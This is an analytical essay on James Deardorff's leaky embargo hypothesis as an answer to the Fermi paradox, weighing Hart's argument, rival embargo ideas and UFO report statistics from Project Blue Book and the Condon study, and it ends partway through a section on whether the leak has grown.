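# Deardorff's leaky embargo hypothesis as an answer to the Fermi paradox

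## The Great Silence and the idea that visitors stay hidden

The leaky embargo hypothesis is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the reasons to expect that extraterrestrial civilizations have reached Earth and the lack of accepted evidence that any has. According to the hypothesis, extraterrestrials know of Earth and avoid open contact, but deliberately let through signs of their presence that are too weak to convince society as a whole, so that humanity can get used to the idea. The American atmospheric scientist James Deardorff proposed it in 1986 and took some UFO reports to be such signs.

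### Why absence needs explaining

The paradox goes back to a lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. On the way there, the physicist Enrico Fermi and some colleagues chatted about flying saucer reports and whether anything could travel faster than light. After the conversation had moved on, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. Herbert York later recalled that Fermi gave a series of estimates and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over, but Edward Teller remembered hardly any such reasoning. Fermi published nothing on the subject, so the argument now named after Fermi is largely the work of other people.

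Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) gives the classic version of the argument. Hart started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He reasoned that if the galaxy had other civilizations, some would have taken up space travel and spread from star to star, as humans spread over the Earth, and they would be here. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

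The argument requires interstellar travel to be possible, even if it is slow. Hart assumed ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light, which would take 88 years to reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars. The crew could spend the voyage in suspended animation, belong to a species that lives for thousands of years, or raise children who finish the trip. The amount of fuel did not look prohibitive either. A ship of mass M at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc², where c is the speed of light. Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc². If a third of that energy goes into moving the ship, F is about 2.14M, and the ship and fuel together have a mass of 3.14M. Stopping at the destination multiplies the starting mass by 3.14 again, so the ship and its fuel have a starting mass of nearly 10M.

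Hart then imagined humans settling the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, with each colony later sending out its own expeditions. The frontier would move outward at roughly the speed of the ships and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each colony waited as long between voyages as a voyage lasts. If extraterrestrials exist but have not had time to get here, their timing is therefore an odd coincidence. The first species capable of star travel would have taken some ten billion years to appear, nearly the age of the galaxy, and the second, ours, would have followed within two million years, a span about 5,000 times shorter.

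Later estimates are longer, but still too short to support the idea that visitors have not had time to arrive. In *An Infrared Search in Our Solar System*, the astronomer Michael Papagiannis (1985) cited an estimate of about 10 million years by Eric Jones of Los Alamos. In the popular essay *Xenology*, the physicist and novelist David Brin cited Jones's later estimate of 60 million years, based on rates of growth and emigration from the settlement of Polynesia.

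| Estimate | Assumptions | Time to fill or cross the galaxy | Share of ten billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | 10% of light speed, no pauses | 650,000 years | 0.0065% |
| Hart | the same, with pauses as long as the voyages | about 1.3 million years | 0.013% |
| Jones, cited by Papagiannis | self-sufficient space colonies, slower ships | about 10 million years | 0.1% |
| Jones, cited by Brin | slow ships, with time for each colony to industrialize | up to 60 million years | 0.6% |

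The argument depends much more on colonies continuing to found new colonies than on the speed of their ships, and William Newman and Carl Sagan challenged that assumption of continued expansion in 1981. They suggested that truly advanced societies would hold their populations steady and feel little pressure to expand. On their very conservative assumptions, the nearest expanding civilization might just barely not have reached us yet. Hart had already responded to explanations of this kind by arguing that a preference for staying at home might explain why the inhabitants of one planet did not come in 600,000 BC, but that their preferences could change and the inhabitants of other planets might not share them.

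Deardorff's hypothesis has to account for the Great Silence, the absence of accepted signals, visits or artefacts from extraterrestrials. Papagiannis, like many writers, uses "Great Silence" and "Fermi paradox" interchangeably. It helps to keep them apart, because the silence is an observation, and it is a paradox only for someone who expected to find evidence of extraterrestrials.

### The premise that nobody is here

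Hart sorted the rival explanations into four groups: space travel is too hard, extraterrestrials chose not to come, they have not had time to get here, or they did come at some point. The last group included what he called the UFO Hypothesis, that extraterrestrials arrived and are still here. He dismissed it in three sentences, writing that it denied Fact A and that he did not need to discuss his reasons for rejecting it because very few astronomers believed it.

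That is a fair way to keep a paper short, but Fact A is an inference that people draw from the lack of accepted evidence of visitors. Proponents of hidden visitors all reject some version of that inference, and how much they reject depends on where they think the visitors are. Fact A, as Hart worded it, is compatible with beings who watch Earth from another star or from a base among the asteroids. But if some UFO reports are signs from visitors, as in Deardorff's hypothesis, then at least their machines are in our atmosphere, and Fact A is false on any natural reading.

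Even Deardorff has to grant a weaker premise, that extraterrestrials have not substantially colonized Earth. The economist Robin Hanson describes the Great Silence this way in *The Great Filter*, and hidden visitors would not change it. Anyone who says they are here has to explain both why we have not noticed them and why they left the planet to us.

A failed search for alien visitors is evidence against them to the extent that the search would probably have found them. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Papagiannis reported most scientists side with, is therefore too broad as it stands. In the early 1980s, though, hardly anyone had searched the solar system for artefacts at all. Robert Freitas calculated in 1983 that a sphere large enough to hold Pluto's orbit has a volume of about 260,000 cubic astronomical units, one astronomical unit being the distance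 from the Earth to the Sun. The best telescopes of the time could have detected a ten-metre object out to one astronomical unit, a volume of about four cubic units, if it was mirror-bright, motionless and tilted just the right way. Anything darker or moving would have been harder to see. Cameras had also mapped less than 50 million of some 100 billion square kilometres of solid surface outside Earth finely enough to show an object one to ten metres across.

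Papagiannis thought hidden visitors would probably settle in the asteroid belt. After generations in space habitats, they would no longer be used to strong gravity and would not want to catch diseases from a planet with life. The belt would also supply metals, organic compounds and perhaps ice. Astronomers had catalogued nearly 3,200 asteroids by then, and a space station among them would have looked like another asteroid. To test the idea, Papagiannis planned to use data from the infrared satellite IRAS, which had scanned the sky for most of 1983. Starting in early 1986, he would search its list of more than 10,000 solar system objects for any that were much warmer than their distance from the Sun would explain.

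All this weakens Hart's premise considerably, at least as it stood in the 1980s (surveys have covered much more of the sky since). It gives less support to a leaky embargo. Freitas conceded at the outset that UFO reports, however persistent, were not convincing evidence, and he left Earth out of his calculation. Visitors who keep their distance could go unnoticed in the unsearched volume, but any who pace cars and aircraft are in the one part of the solar system where billions of people might see them.

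### Reasons for keeping quiet

In this literature, an embargo is a policy among extraterrestrials of withholding open contact from Earth. Open contact is contact so plain that scientists, governments and the public could not reasonably deny it. The idea dates back at least to the 1930s, when the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky responded to people who took the lack of visitors as proof that extraterrestrials did not exist. He argued that extraterrestrials were leaving humanity alone so that it could develop in its own way.

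John Ball gave the idea its best-known form in 1973. In Ball's zoo hypothesis, extraterrestrials have set Earth aside as something like a wildlife preserve because they value life that develops undisturbed. Ball also considered a version in which Earth is a laboratory and we are the experiment, and called it morbid and grotesque.

Four years later Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris proposed a more self-interested motive. A civilization that can cross interstellar space has little need of our metals or land, but it might still want knowledge. A young culture could have some to contribute if it gets the chance to think for itself, and early contact would spoil that chance. Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues (2005) summarize the proposal in *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation*, writing that interference would cut our development short if it came before we knew enough to understand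 where the visitors could have come from and how large a head start they had. This is the earlier idea closest to Deardorff's own, because the reason for the silence can cease to apply.

In Papagiannis's "galactic quarantine", which he first proposed in 1978, the extraterrestrials are warier. They are waiting to see whether we survive our technological crisis or destroy ourselves, and will admit us to galactic society only if we survive. In another version, Papagiannis imagined them still debating whether to help us or crush us.

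In the 1981 paper in which they argued for slow expansion, Newman and Sagan also suggested that advanced civilizations might be bound by law, a "Codex Galactica", to treat emerging societies delicately. If somebody upheld it, such a code could restrain even civilizations that had no interest in conservation or in our future ideas. But it is unclear whether anyone could hold many civilizations to a single rule, a concern that applies to every proposal of this kind.

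By 1983 there were enough of these suggestions for Brin to survey them in a long review, *The 'Great Silence'*. Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprints its conclusion, which ends with the image of a nursery where adults speak quietly so they don't disturb a dreaming child. Brin thought it possible that some long-lived early culture had taught later ones to respect the hidden potential of young life. A few lines earlier, in a passage that people who cite the nursery sometimes leave out, Brin found only two hypotheses wholly consistent with both observation and "non-exclusivity", roughly the demand that an answer should not rely on every civilization behaving alike. One was "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that destroy new civilizations by homing in on their radio signals. The other was "ecological holocaust", in which waves of colonists ruin the planets where intelligence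 might have evolved, then die out and leave the region empty. In *Xenology* Brin called ideas like the zoo "almost innately untestable", a complaint Hart also made.

These motives differ in how well they explain why Earth was never colonized. Brin pointed out that for two billion years Earth had only primitive single-celled organisms. A visiting ship could have changed everything that came after just by leaving its rubbish behind, even if it landed no settlers. So the restraint, if it was restraint, began long before there was a human culture to protect. Ball's conservationists would have had a reason to keep off a planet of microbes. Kuiper and Morris's knowledge-seekers would have had one only if they were thinking extremely far ahead, and a quarantine on dangerous technology would have had no purpose when nobody on Earth could build any. The most natural solution is Papagiannis's suggestion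 that people who live in space habitats may never have wanted the planet.

Most of these proposals describe, or at least allow, a sealed embargo that lets no sign of the visitors through. Deardorff kept protection as the motive but proposed an embargo that lets some signs through, arguing that total silence would only delay the shock it was supposed to prevent.

### James Deardorff

Deardorff (1928–2014) was already well known as an atmospheric scientist when he took up the subject. He worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, from 1962 to 1978. There he ran what were probably the first three-dimensional computer simulations of turbulent flow detailed enough to follow the large eddies that carry most of the energy, a method now called large-eddy simulation. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. James W. Deardorff* lists more than a hundred publications and the American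 Meteorological Society's Rossby Medal for 1978, the society's highest award for atmospheric science. That year he moved to Oregon State University as a research professor, and he retired in 1986.

Deardorff's interest in UFOs began in Oregon in the late 1970s. In an account quoted in the Corvallis Advocate's *In Celebration of World UFO Day*, he recalled "soon deciding that the evidence points conclusively towards its being a reality", and realizing by 1985 that his research interests had switched permanently. He had his first sighting in 1986, when he saw a dark balloon-like object with points of glitter from an office window on campus. He was already convinced that the reports were evidence of something real when he worked out why visitors might behave this way, so the reports were part of what he set out to explain, and their existence cannot also count as a successful prediction. In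 later years he also wrote about the Talmud of Jmmanuel, a text supposedly found by the controversial UFO photographer Billy Meier, which he believed linked the life of Jesus with extraterrestrials. The embargo argument does not depend on that work.

Deardorff made the argument in three papers. "Possible Extraterrestrial Strategy for Earth" appeared in 1986 in the Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society, which had also published Hart's article and Brin's review. The second paper appeared in the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society in 1987, and the third, written with Bernard Haisch, Bruce Maccabee and Harold Puthoff, appeared in the same journal in 2005.

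Deardorff and colleagues also try to sharpen the Fermi paradox in their 2005 paper, using an argument from the physicist Ken Olum. According to inflation theory, in which the early universe expanded enormously fast, the universe may well be infinite. Somewhere in it there should be civilizations that fill whole galaxies, and these would contain far more individuals than civilizations confined to one planet. If you reason as though you were picked at random from everyone who exists, you should expect to belong to one of the large civilizations, but we apparently don't. Olum presented this as a conflict between that way of reasoning and what we see. Deardorff and colleagues resolve it by supposing that we do belong to a large civilization without knowing it, and they conclude that "we are alone" is no longer a tenable answer.

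That conclusion is premature, because the same conflict could show that galaxy-filling civilizations hardly ever arise, or that we should not reason as if we were picked at random, and nothing in the cosmology favours Deardorff's explanation over these. Their other addition is more modest and better supported. Suitable stars in the part of the galaxy most hospitable to complex life are on average about a billion years older than the Sun, so a civilization that arose around one of them could be far ahead of us. Visitors that advanced could presumably hide if they wanted to, and if people do sometimes see them, it is natural to ask whether the visitors intended it.

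## How a leaky embargo is meant to work

Deardorff and colleagues give the fullest version of his reasoning in their 2005 paper, where they use the visitors' reported behaviour to try to infer their strategy. They cite Deardorff's 1986 paper for the leaky embargo itself.

Deardorff summarized the 1986 paper in a 1997 interview with David Stauth of Oregon State University, quoted in the Corvallis Advocate. Deardorff said the aliens in charge are more ethical than we are and want us to know about them, but not so suddenly that the news threatens the "governmental, financial, cultural, and religious foundations on which we depend". The 1987 paper, "Examination of the Embargo Hypothesis as an Explanation for the Great Silence", considered the embargo as an answer to the Fermi paradox.

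### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the 2005 version of the argument goes like this:

1. Advanced visitors, or at least their machines, are here.
2. They are at least as ethical as we are, though they also look after their own safety.
3. Sudden open contact could throw society into chaos and bring down governments.
4. A sealed embargo would only postpone that upheaval to the day the visitors lifted it.
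5. Visitors who want to spare us the upheaval therefore have to let signs through beforehand, a little at a time.

Deardorff's hypothesis differs from the zoo hypothesis at step four. Ball, quoted in IFLScience's *The Zoo Hypothesis*, predicted that "we shall never find them because they do not want to be found". Deardorff and colleagues see a "serious inconsistency" in extraterrestrials keeping themselves totally secret while wishing to protect us from shock.

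They are right about that combination, but step four applies only to visitors who plan to reveal themselves one day, since any others would have nothing to prepare us for. It also assumes that we won't become readier on our own. If the visitors are waiting until we know enough to understand them, as Kuiper and Morris proposed, the same growth in knowledge might soften the shock without any leak.

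There is another gap between steps four and five, because disclosure can be gradual without being ambiguous. In his book *Xenology* (1979), Robert Freitas ranked kinds of contact by risk. The mildest is an exchange of radio messages, in which only information travels and a reply takes decades or centuries. A landing with clear notice and permission is considerably riskier, and a sudden physical confrontation without warning is the most dangerous. Considerate visitors could work their way up this scale, starting with an unmistakable signal from what looked like a distant star, so the evidence would not depend on witnesses who might have mistaken Venus for a spacecraft.

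Deardorff could reply that a confirmed signal would reach everyone at once and could not be taken back, while visitors who show themselves to a few people can stop if it goes badly. This is a decent reason to prefer sightings, but it makes the leak only one of several considerate policies, which is a weaker conclusion than step five.

Deardorff's hypothesis has an answer to a common complaint about UFO reports. Lane (2025) collects several versions of the complaint in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*. Isaac Asimov found it inconceivable that anyone would cross interstellar space to play games with us for decades, and more recently a White House liaison to NASA doubted that visitors would spend so much energy to come here and "hide badly". In Deardorff's account, the visitors hide badly on purpose because they want some people to see them. The complaint is stronger against hypotheses in which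 the visitors are trying to stay secret.

### Controlling the leak

Deardorff and colleagues infer that the visitors keep the leak small. By their account, since widely reported sightings began in 1947, no object has stayed in a prominent place long enough for the news media to gather, shown a large enough crowd what it can do, or left enough evidence to convince many scientists. They suspect that "this chary behavior may be no accident".

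They treat reports of an object pacing a car or an aircraft as a key category. Suppose a couple are driving north at night and a bright light to their left keeps level with them for several miles. It could still be a planet, which is so distant that it would also seem to keep up with the car. Then the road bends sharply right and the car heads east. A planet in the west would now be behind them, so if the light is still to their left, it is in the north and must have moved. The engine then falters and the light shoots away, ending an encounter that lasted ten minutes.

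The couple can conclude that the light was not a planet or a star. If it matched several of their turns, it was probably following them, though a reflection in the window would also have seemed to follow them. They may well decide that somebody was steering it. According to Deardorff and colleagues, such encounters are meant to let isolated groups of witnesses know that the occupants of the craft are aware of them.

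An investigator who interviews the couple has less evidence, but can check the road map, work out where the planets were and see whether the two accounts agree. Some of the aircraft cases also include a radar detection, which makes a simple mistake by the witnesses less likely. Someone who has collected dozens of these reports may notice a pattern that no single couple could. But in the case of the car, the conclusion still depends on two startled people correctly remembering where the light was.

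A university physics department or an air force has only the investigator's file. Its staff cannot repeat the observation and have no object to examine, so they can leave the case open without changing their views. If the witnesses talk to a reporter, newspaper readers get a few paragraphs.

A ten-minute encounter can therefore come close to open contact for two witnesses while giving everyone else very little evidence. This part of the hypothesis is clever because it doesn't require a conspiracy or unusually stubborn scientists. The leak stays small even if everyone reasons sensibly from the evidence they have.

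### How the embargo would end

According to the Corvallis Advocate, Deardorff believed that the visitors are revealing themselves to people whose beliefs can accommodate the experience, and that the number of these people will grow. Deardorff and colleagues similarly describe the UFO phenomenon as a "grass-roots educational programme" that has run since at least 1947. They don't specify a threshold at which the preparation would be complete.

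For this to work, the visitors have to choose their witnesses well. That is hard to reconcile with the 2005 paper, in which people watch the pacing objects "frantically" and some who get too close are injured. The visitors may choose badly, or may choose places and times rather than people, but in either case they are less considerate than step five implies.

The number of people who accept the visitors would also not necessarily keep growing. If sightings happen at a steady rate in a population of steady size, the number of living witnesses rises for about a human lifetime and then levels off, as older witnesses die and new ones replace them. A leak that began in 1947 is now close to that point. For acceptance to keep growing much beyond it, the visitors would have to appear more often or the witnesses would have to persuade others. Persuasion is harder because those people would have only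 the witnesses' accounts to go on.

### Neither conquest nor help

Deardorff and colleagues look for support for step two in how the supposed visitors have behaved. Nobody has colonized, conquered or exterminated us, either in the 56 years they count from the first widely reported sightings or in the millennia before, and official panels have found no direct threat to national security. Deardorff and colleagues regard this as consistent with something like Newman and Sagan's Codex Galactica.

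On the other hand, the visitors have evidently done nothing to prevent war, famine or disease. Reports of close encounters are also mixed, with some witnesses saying they were harmed and others saying an encounter healed an injury or illness. Deardorff and colleagues conclude that the visitors' dealings with humans are on a "neutrally benevolent" ethical level overall. This is more guarded than the claim in the 1997 interview that the aliens in charge are more ethical than we are.

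The phrase fits the record well enough but explains little, because almost any mixture of harm, help and indifference short of an invasion could be described the same way. It also leaves a moral problem, as visitors who could cross interstellar space could presumably have prevented some of the tens of millions of deaths from famines and epidemics since 1947. If they held back for our own good, they must have judged that the shock of open contact would be worse than those deaths.

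In 1986, the year of Deardorff's first paper, Allen Tough also thought that advanced extraterrestrials might be observing us unobtrusively, but he expected them to want to give significant help. This could include long-term work on reducing grave dangers, or instant intervention to avoid a nuclear holocaust. So the restraint that Deardorff and colleagues describe does not follow from benevolence alone.

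The best defence is that large-scale help would itself be open contact. If visitors ended a famine, someone would almost certainly ask where the food came from. Smaller interventions might go unnoticed, and we would have no record of a catastrophe that visitors had quietly prevented, so they may have helped more than we know. But this doesn't explain why they would let a disease spread when they could have stopped it in secret.

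Visitors may also conceal themselves purely out of self-interest. Lane argues that any rational civilization would want to preserve itself and acquire resources, whatever its ultimate goals were. It would therefore have reason to gather information about inhabited planets in secret and to eliminate potential rivals before they became an imminent danger. Deardorff and colleagues reject the idea that the most aggressive species dominate space travel, because such a species would not have left us to develop freely. But the visitors Lane describes would also leave us alone until they considered us a potential threat.

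Lane also accuses the founders of the radio search for extraterrestrials of a "mirror image fallacy", the mistake of attributing your own values to a stranger. The charge fits step two at least as well. Deardorff can reply that Lane's watchers have no obvious reason to show themselves to motorists. A deliberate leak, if there is one, would suggest that the visitors want us to know about them, though possibly for reasons other than our welfare.

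### Whether contact would be a shock

Deardorff and colleagues give no evidence for step three when they introduce it. They report that most proponents of hidden visitors think abrupt contact could cause chaos, and they rely on that view. They wait until their conclusion to cite the Brookings report, which was prepared for NASA and published by the House of Representatives in 1961. They cite it for the claim that the visitors' technological head start would greatly shock many scientists as well as ordinary citizens.

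The report's full title is "Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs". A proposal for studies can give reasons to take a danger seriously, but it can't show what the studies would find. Even a great shock to scientists would be much less serious than the fall of governments. Step three is therefore an assumption, which the Brookings report makes somewhat more respectable but does not establish.

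The assumption that learning of the visitors would topple governments also depends on the kind of contact. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out that contact could take many forms, with very different consequences, and that people who discuss it often pick a scenario that reflects their own hopes and fears. Deardorff's visitors have supposedly been around for decades without attacking anyone. Learning that might be humiliating, or even reassuring, but there is no obvious reason for it to bring down a government.

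The little experience we have suggests that people would react calmly to contact, but it is poor evidence. Freitas quotes the science writer Ian Ridpath, who joined several hundred people at Caxton Hall in London in 1973 to hear Duncan Lunan describe a possible radio message from an alien probe. The press had publicized the meeting widely, but no crowds tried to force their way in, and the audience stayed calm. Ridpath concluded that people were either thoroughly prepared to meet extraterrestrials or did not believe what they were hearing. Because they may not have believed it, the meeting is almost no guide to how people would react to open contact, which would be impossible to doubt.

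In Deardorff's defence, step three does not have to be probable. Cautious visitors might think decades of waiting were justified to avoid even a small chance of social collapse, especially if waiting did them little harm. But it may do us a good deal of harm, as the famines and epidemics suggest, and ethical visitors would have to consider that too.

### Preparation or dismissal

If contact would be dangerous and the visitors chose to prepare us with ambiguous signs, there should be some indication after nearly eighty years that the preparation is working. But discussion of the subject has not changed much. In *UFOs Won't Go Away* (Kloor, 2019), the historian Kathryn Dorsch describes recent appeals to treat UFO incidents as a national security matter and finds it stunning that "the rhetoric hasn't changed since the late 1940s".

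Scientists may even have learned the opposite lesson, to ignore the leak. Villarroel and Krisciunas (2024) write in *A Civilian Astronomer's Guide to UAP Research* that the field has historically been stigmatized as pseudoscience because it generally lacks robust evidence. Under a leaky embargo, the visitors withhold robust evidence on purpose to keep the leak small, so the embargo itself would produce this stigma.

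Deardorff and colleagues put much of the blame on people. They describe a "curtain of ridicule" that has hung over the subject since the 1950s, and trace it partly to the CIA's Robertson panel of 1953, which recommended a programme of debunking. Journalists picked up phrases like "little green men", and the most credible witnesses became the most reluctant to speak. Some of this may be true, but it does not justify the strategy. Visitors who understood us well enough to worry about our religions and financial systems should have foreseen that we would laugh at people who reported flying saucers. If they did not, they have had decades to notice and change their approach.

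The visitors could prepare scientists far better by leaving a few artefacts than by showing another light beside a road. *Equivocal encounters* describes a hypothetical world in which people since about 1950 have found a small number of artefacts that suggest the engineering needed for spaceflight and are hard to attribute to any culture or military programme on Earth. These finds give people there good reasons to believe in visits, though the evidence is not conclusive. But laboratories could keep an artefact and go on testing it, so the visitors could no longer control how much it revealed. That may be a good reason to avoid artefacts, though it means accepting a leak that hardly reaches scientists at all.

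A more promising reply is that people can be prepared for alien visitors without believing UFO reports. Someone who thinks every report is nonsense is still familiar with the idea of a visitor from another world, so it would not be new to them if one landed. The stigma may also be fading, as Villarroel and Krisciunas note that astronomers and the military have recently taken an interest. The Corvallis Advocate cites a 2015 YouGov poll in which more than half of Americans said they believed that intelligent alien life exists.

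But people can believe in aliens without believing that any have visited Earth, and they can get used to the idea of extraterrestrials without the visitors' help. In an interview about the radio search in *Exploring the Contact Paradox*, Gilster (2020) remarks on how excited the public gets about contact in films. Astronomy and fiction would probably have made the idea familiar even if nobody had ever reported a flying saucer, so it is hard to credit the visitors with much of the preparation. Deardorff and colleagues themselves write that open contact would still come as a great shock after more than two generations of UFO reports, which implies that much of the preparation remained to be done.

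## UFO reports as evidence of a leak

Deardorff and colleagues think their hypothesis has an advantage over a sealed embargo because it "may be verifiable" if UFO reports count as evidence, whereas the zoo hypothesis "may be unverifiable".

Visitors who show themselves could leave evidence that people can check, such as a piece of metal that no human process could have made, or a flight path that several instruments in different places recorded at once. But in Deardorff's hypothesis the visitors keep the evidence weak, so proof would mean that they had made a mistake or decided to end the embargo. Until then we should expect a stream of ambiguous reports, as we should if nobody is here.

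Evidence against the hypothesis is even harder to find. If investigators trace a sighting to a balloon, a proponent can say it was never one of the leaks, and if a decade passes without a good case, that the visitors may have been cautious. Deardorff and colleagues name no observation that would change their minds. UFO reports can still make the hypothesis more or less probable, but only if they differ from those people would make if there were no visitors.

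### Better reports, more unknowns

The best evidence of such a difference comes from the Battelle Memorial Institute, an Ohio research organization that analysed 3,201 reports from 1947 to 1952 for Project Blue Book, the US Air Force's UFO investigation. According to Deardorff and colleagues, the analysts could not identify the object in 30% of the civilian and 38% of the military sightings that they rated excellent, compared with only about 15% and 20% of those they rated poor. The argument is that if every report were a mistake by the witness or the analyst, unidentified objects should become rarer as the reports get better.

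The combined figures in *UFO studies research papers & books*, a page on the UFO research site NOUFORS, fit these percentages. The last column below excludes the reports analysts set aside for lack of information.

| Quality | Reports | Unknown | Insufficient information | Unknown, among reports with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 308 | 35.1% | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| Good | 1,070 | 26.4% | 3.1% | 27.2% |
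| Doubtful | 1,298 | 15.6% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Poor | 525 | 18.3% | 19.6% | 22.7% |

The pattern is real and counts against the idea that UFO reports come mainly from unreliable people, but it is weaker than it looks. The analysts put a fifth of the poor reports in the "insufficient information" category, where they could not count as unknown. Without those reports, the gap between excellent and poor shrinks from about 17 percentage points to 14. The share of unknowns also doesn't rise steadily with quality, since poor reports stayed unknown more often than doubtful ones.

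The rest of the gap may come from how investigators identify sightings. A vague report of a light in the sky fits a star, an aircraft or a balloon, so an analyst can easily pick one. A detailed report rules out more candidates, and a wrong detail can rule out the right one. In the copy of their study in the Project Blue Book Archive, the Battelle analysts warn that the average person cannot accurately estimate the speed, distance or size of an object in the air. They add that some witnesses waited several years before reporting their sightings.

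A recent case shows how a good report can mislead. In September 2026 the US Department of War released an infrared video from a military aircraft over the Middle East, along with a mission report describing six small spheres that changed direction quickly and flew at an estimated 480 miles per hour. That speed, if correct, would rule out birds. In *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2026) measured the brightness of each object in every frame. Each object brightened and dimmed 7.1 to 7.9 times a second, at a slightly different rate from the others or out of step with them, as six birds flapping their wings would. To check whether the video itself caused the flicker, they added dots of constant brightness to it, and the dots barely flickered.

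The objects' speed was probably an illusion caused by the aircraft's own motion. Nobody had measured the distance to them, and a nearly motionless object at about three-quarters of the aircraft's height would have seemed to move fast across the sea. At that height, each object would have been at most about 30 centimetres across. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that a small flock of birds is the best explanation. They also found similar flickering in 27 objects in twelve other military videos.

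NOUFORS also cites a statistical test in the Battelle study as showing a less than 1% chance that the unknowns were "just missed knowns". The test compared features such as colour, shape and speed between the knowns and unknowns. But analysts call a report unknown because its features don't match those of familiar objects, so the two groups should differ even if every object was ordinary.

Later reports are harder to reconcile with real craft. If visitors had caused many of the unknowns, better investigation should have left those cases unexplained. The Air Technical Intelligence Center's *Project Blue Book Special Report No. 14* (1955), which published the Battelle results, adds 854 reports from 1953 and 1954, of which 9% stayed unknown. After an Air Force squadron began sending people to the scene soon after a sighting, the share fell to 3%, out of 131 reports in early 1955. Investigators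 may have been too eager to explain cases away, but the share of reports with too little information to judge also fell, from 17% to 7%, which suggests that they were learning more.

Deardorff and colleagues give a higher figure for the following years, writing that some 20% of Blue Book's sightings from 1953 to 1965 were unexplained if cases with insufficient data are included. In the Air Force totals reprinted in the Department of the Navy's *UFO Fact Sheet* (1999), 253 of the 7,704 reports from those years, or 3.3%, are unidentified. Most of their 20% therefore consists of reports that were too incomplete to judge, such as those without a date or a direction.

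### The Condon Report and New Zealand

The Air Force closed Blue Book in 1969 after a study at the University of Colorado under the physicist Edward Condon. Condon concluded that 21 years of UFO research had added nothing to science. Deardorff and colleagues reply that Condon wrote this summary alone, took no part in the investigations and had indicated his conclusion in advance. They also cite James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist who criticized the study and counted more than thirty cases, out of roughly ninety, that the report left unexplained.

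The complaint about the summary seems fair, but the one-third figure overstates the share of UFO reports that resist explanation. A National Academy of Sciences panel that reviewed the study noted that ten of its 59 detailed case studies predated the project and were included because they were so well documented. The Colorado team found plausible ordinary causes for about 90% of UFO reports in general. None of the 35 photographic cases it examined proved to show a real and highly strange object.

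The panel called extraterrestrial visits "the least likely explanation" of UFOs. Its eleven members had less than two months to review a report of well over a thousand pages and did not reinvestigate the cases, so the verdict shows what eminent scientists thought of the study but adds little new evidence.

The most impressive case Deardorff and colleagues describe took place off the north-east coast of New Zealand's South Island on 31 December 1978. There were eight witnesses, and a film camera on an aircraft recorded bright lights in colour. Radar in the air and on the ground also detected unknown objects, which apparently moved in response to the aircraft. Deardorff and colleagues write that the sightings "have defied all mundane explanations", and cite two papers for this, both by Deardorff's co-author Bruce Maccabee.

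Sceptics have suggested explanations including the extremely bright lamps of squid boats, planets and false radar echoes. *A Die-Hard Issue* (Haines, 1997), a history of the CIA's interest in UFOs, reports that after radar operators in Washington tracked mysterious blips in July 1952, civil aviation investigators found that layers of warm air over cold commonly caused such false echoes. Lights that seem to respond to an aircraft's movements are also ambiguous, because a distant light can seem to follow a moving observer, as a planet seems to keep up with a car.

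The strength of this case depends on whether the radar and the camera recorded the same objects. If they did, a boat and a false radar echo are both poor explanations. If they did not, a boat could account for the film and the weather for the radar, and together the two records would seem to be stronger evidence than they are. The case is still stronger than a witness's account of a light beside a road, but even a real unknown object would not show that anyone had sent it to prepare us for contact.

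### What an unexplained residue proves

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability based on evidence, helps show how much these cases should matter. Suppose someone initially gives the leaky embargo hypothesis a 1% probability. Let E be the evidence that some reports remain unexplained but inconclusive after decades of investigation. If the hypothesis is true, the visitors would want such reports to remain, so let E be 90% likely in that case.

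E is also likely without visitors. People see unfamiliar things briefly and in bad light, and investigators often arrive too late to find out what they were. *The Search for Technosignatures*, a 2026 review of ways to look for alien technology, notes that the last 5–10% of reports may be unexplainable simply for lack of credible data. So let E be 80% likely if there are no visitors. The new probability is then

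(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) = 0.009 / 0.801 ≈ 1.1%.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends mostly on the ratio between 90% and 80%, which is close to one. Someone who starts at 30% ends up at about 32.5%, so believers and sceptics can reason correctly from the same residue and still disagree almost as much as before.

More reports of the same quality also add little evidence. The cases are not independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply the likelihood ratio once for every unexplained case and let hundreds of weak cases add up to near certainty. If unexplained reports are common without visitors, we should expect a large number of them from a large number of witnesses.

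The Battelle pattern, in which the share of unidentified cases rose with the quality of the reports, could be stronger evidence. If the pattern were three times as likely under the embargo as without it, it alone would raise odds of 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%. To justify a ratio of three, we would need to know how often ordinary objects produce the same pattern. Researchers could collect reports of known objects, such as research balloons and satellite re-entries, and have one team grade the reports while another tries to identify the objects without being told what they were. If the share left unidentified fell steadily as the grades improved, the Battelle result would be surprising without visitors, but if it rose, the ratio would be close to one.

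Until such a test is done, a likelihood ratio of three is generous. The insufficient-information category explains part of the pattern, and the flock of birds shows that the detail in a good report can hide an ordinary cause. A ratio of 1.5 seems easier to defend, and it would raise a probability of 1% to only about 1.5%.

### Whether the leak has grown

The hypothesis makes one somewhat testable prediction. If the signs are meant to prepare us for contact, they should become more frequent or more convincing. Signs that stayed the same or faded over eighty years would seem unlikely to serve that purpose.

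The Air Force totals in the Department of the Navy fact sheet run the wrong way after 1952:

| Years | Reports | Unidentified | Share unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1951 | 843 | 90 | 10.7% |
| 1952 | 1,501 | 303 | 20.2% |
| 1953–1959 | 4,234 | 162 | 3.8% |
| 1960–1969 | 6,040 | 146 | 2.4% |

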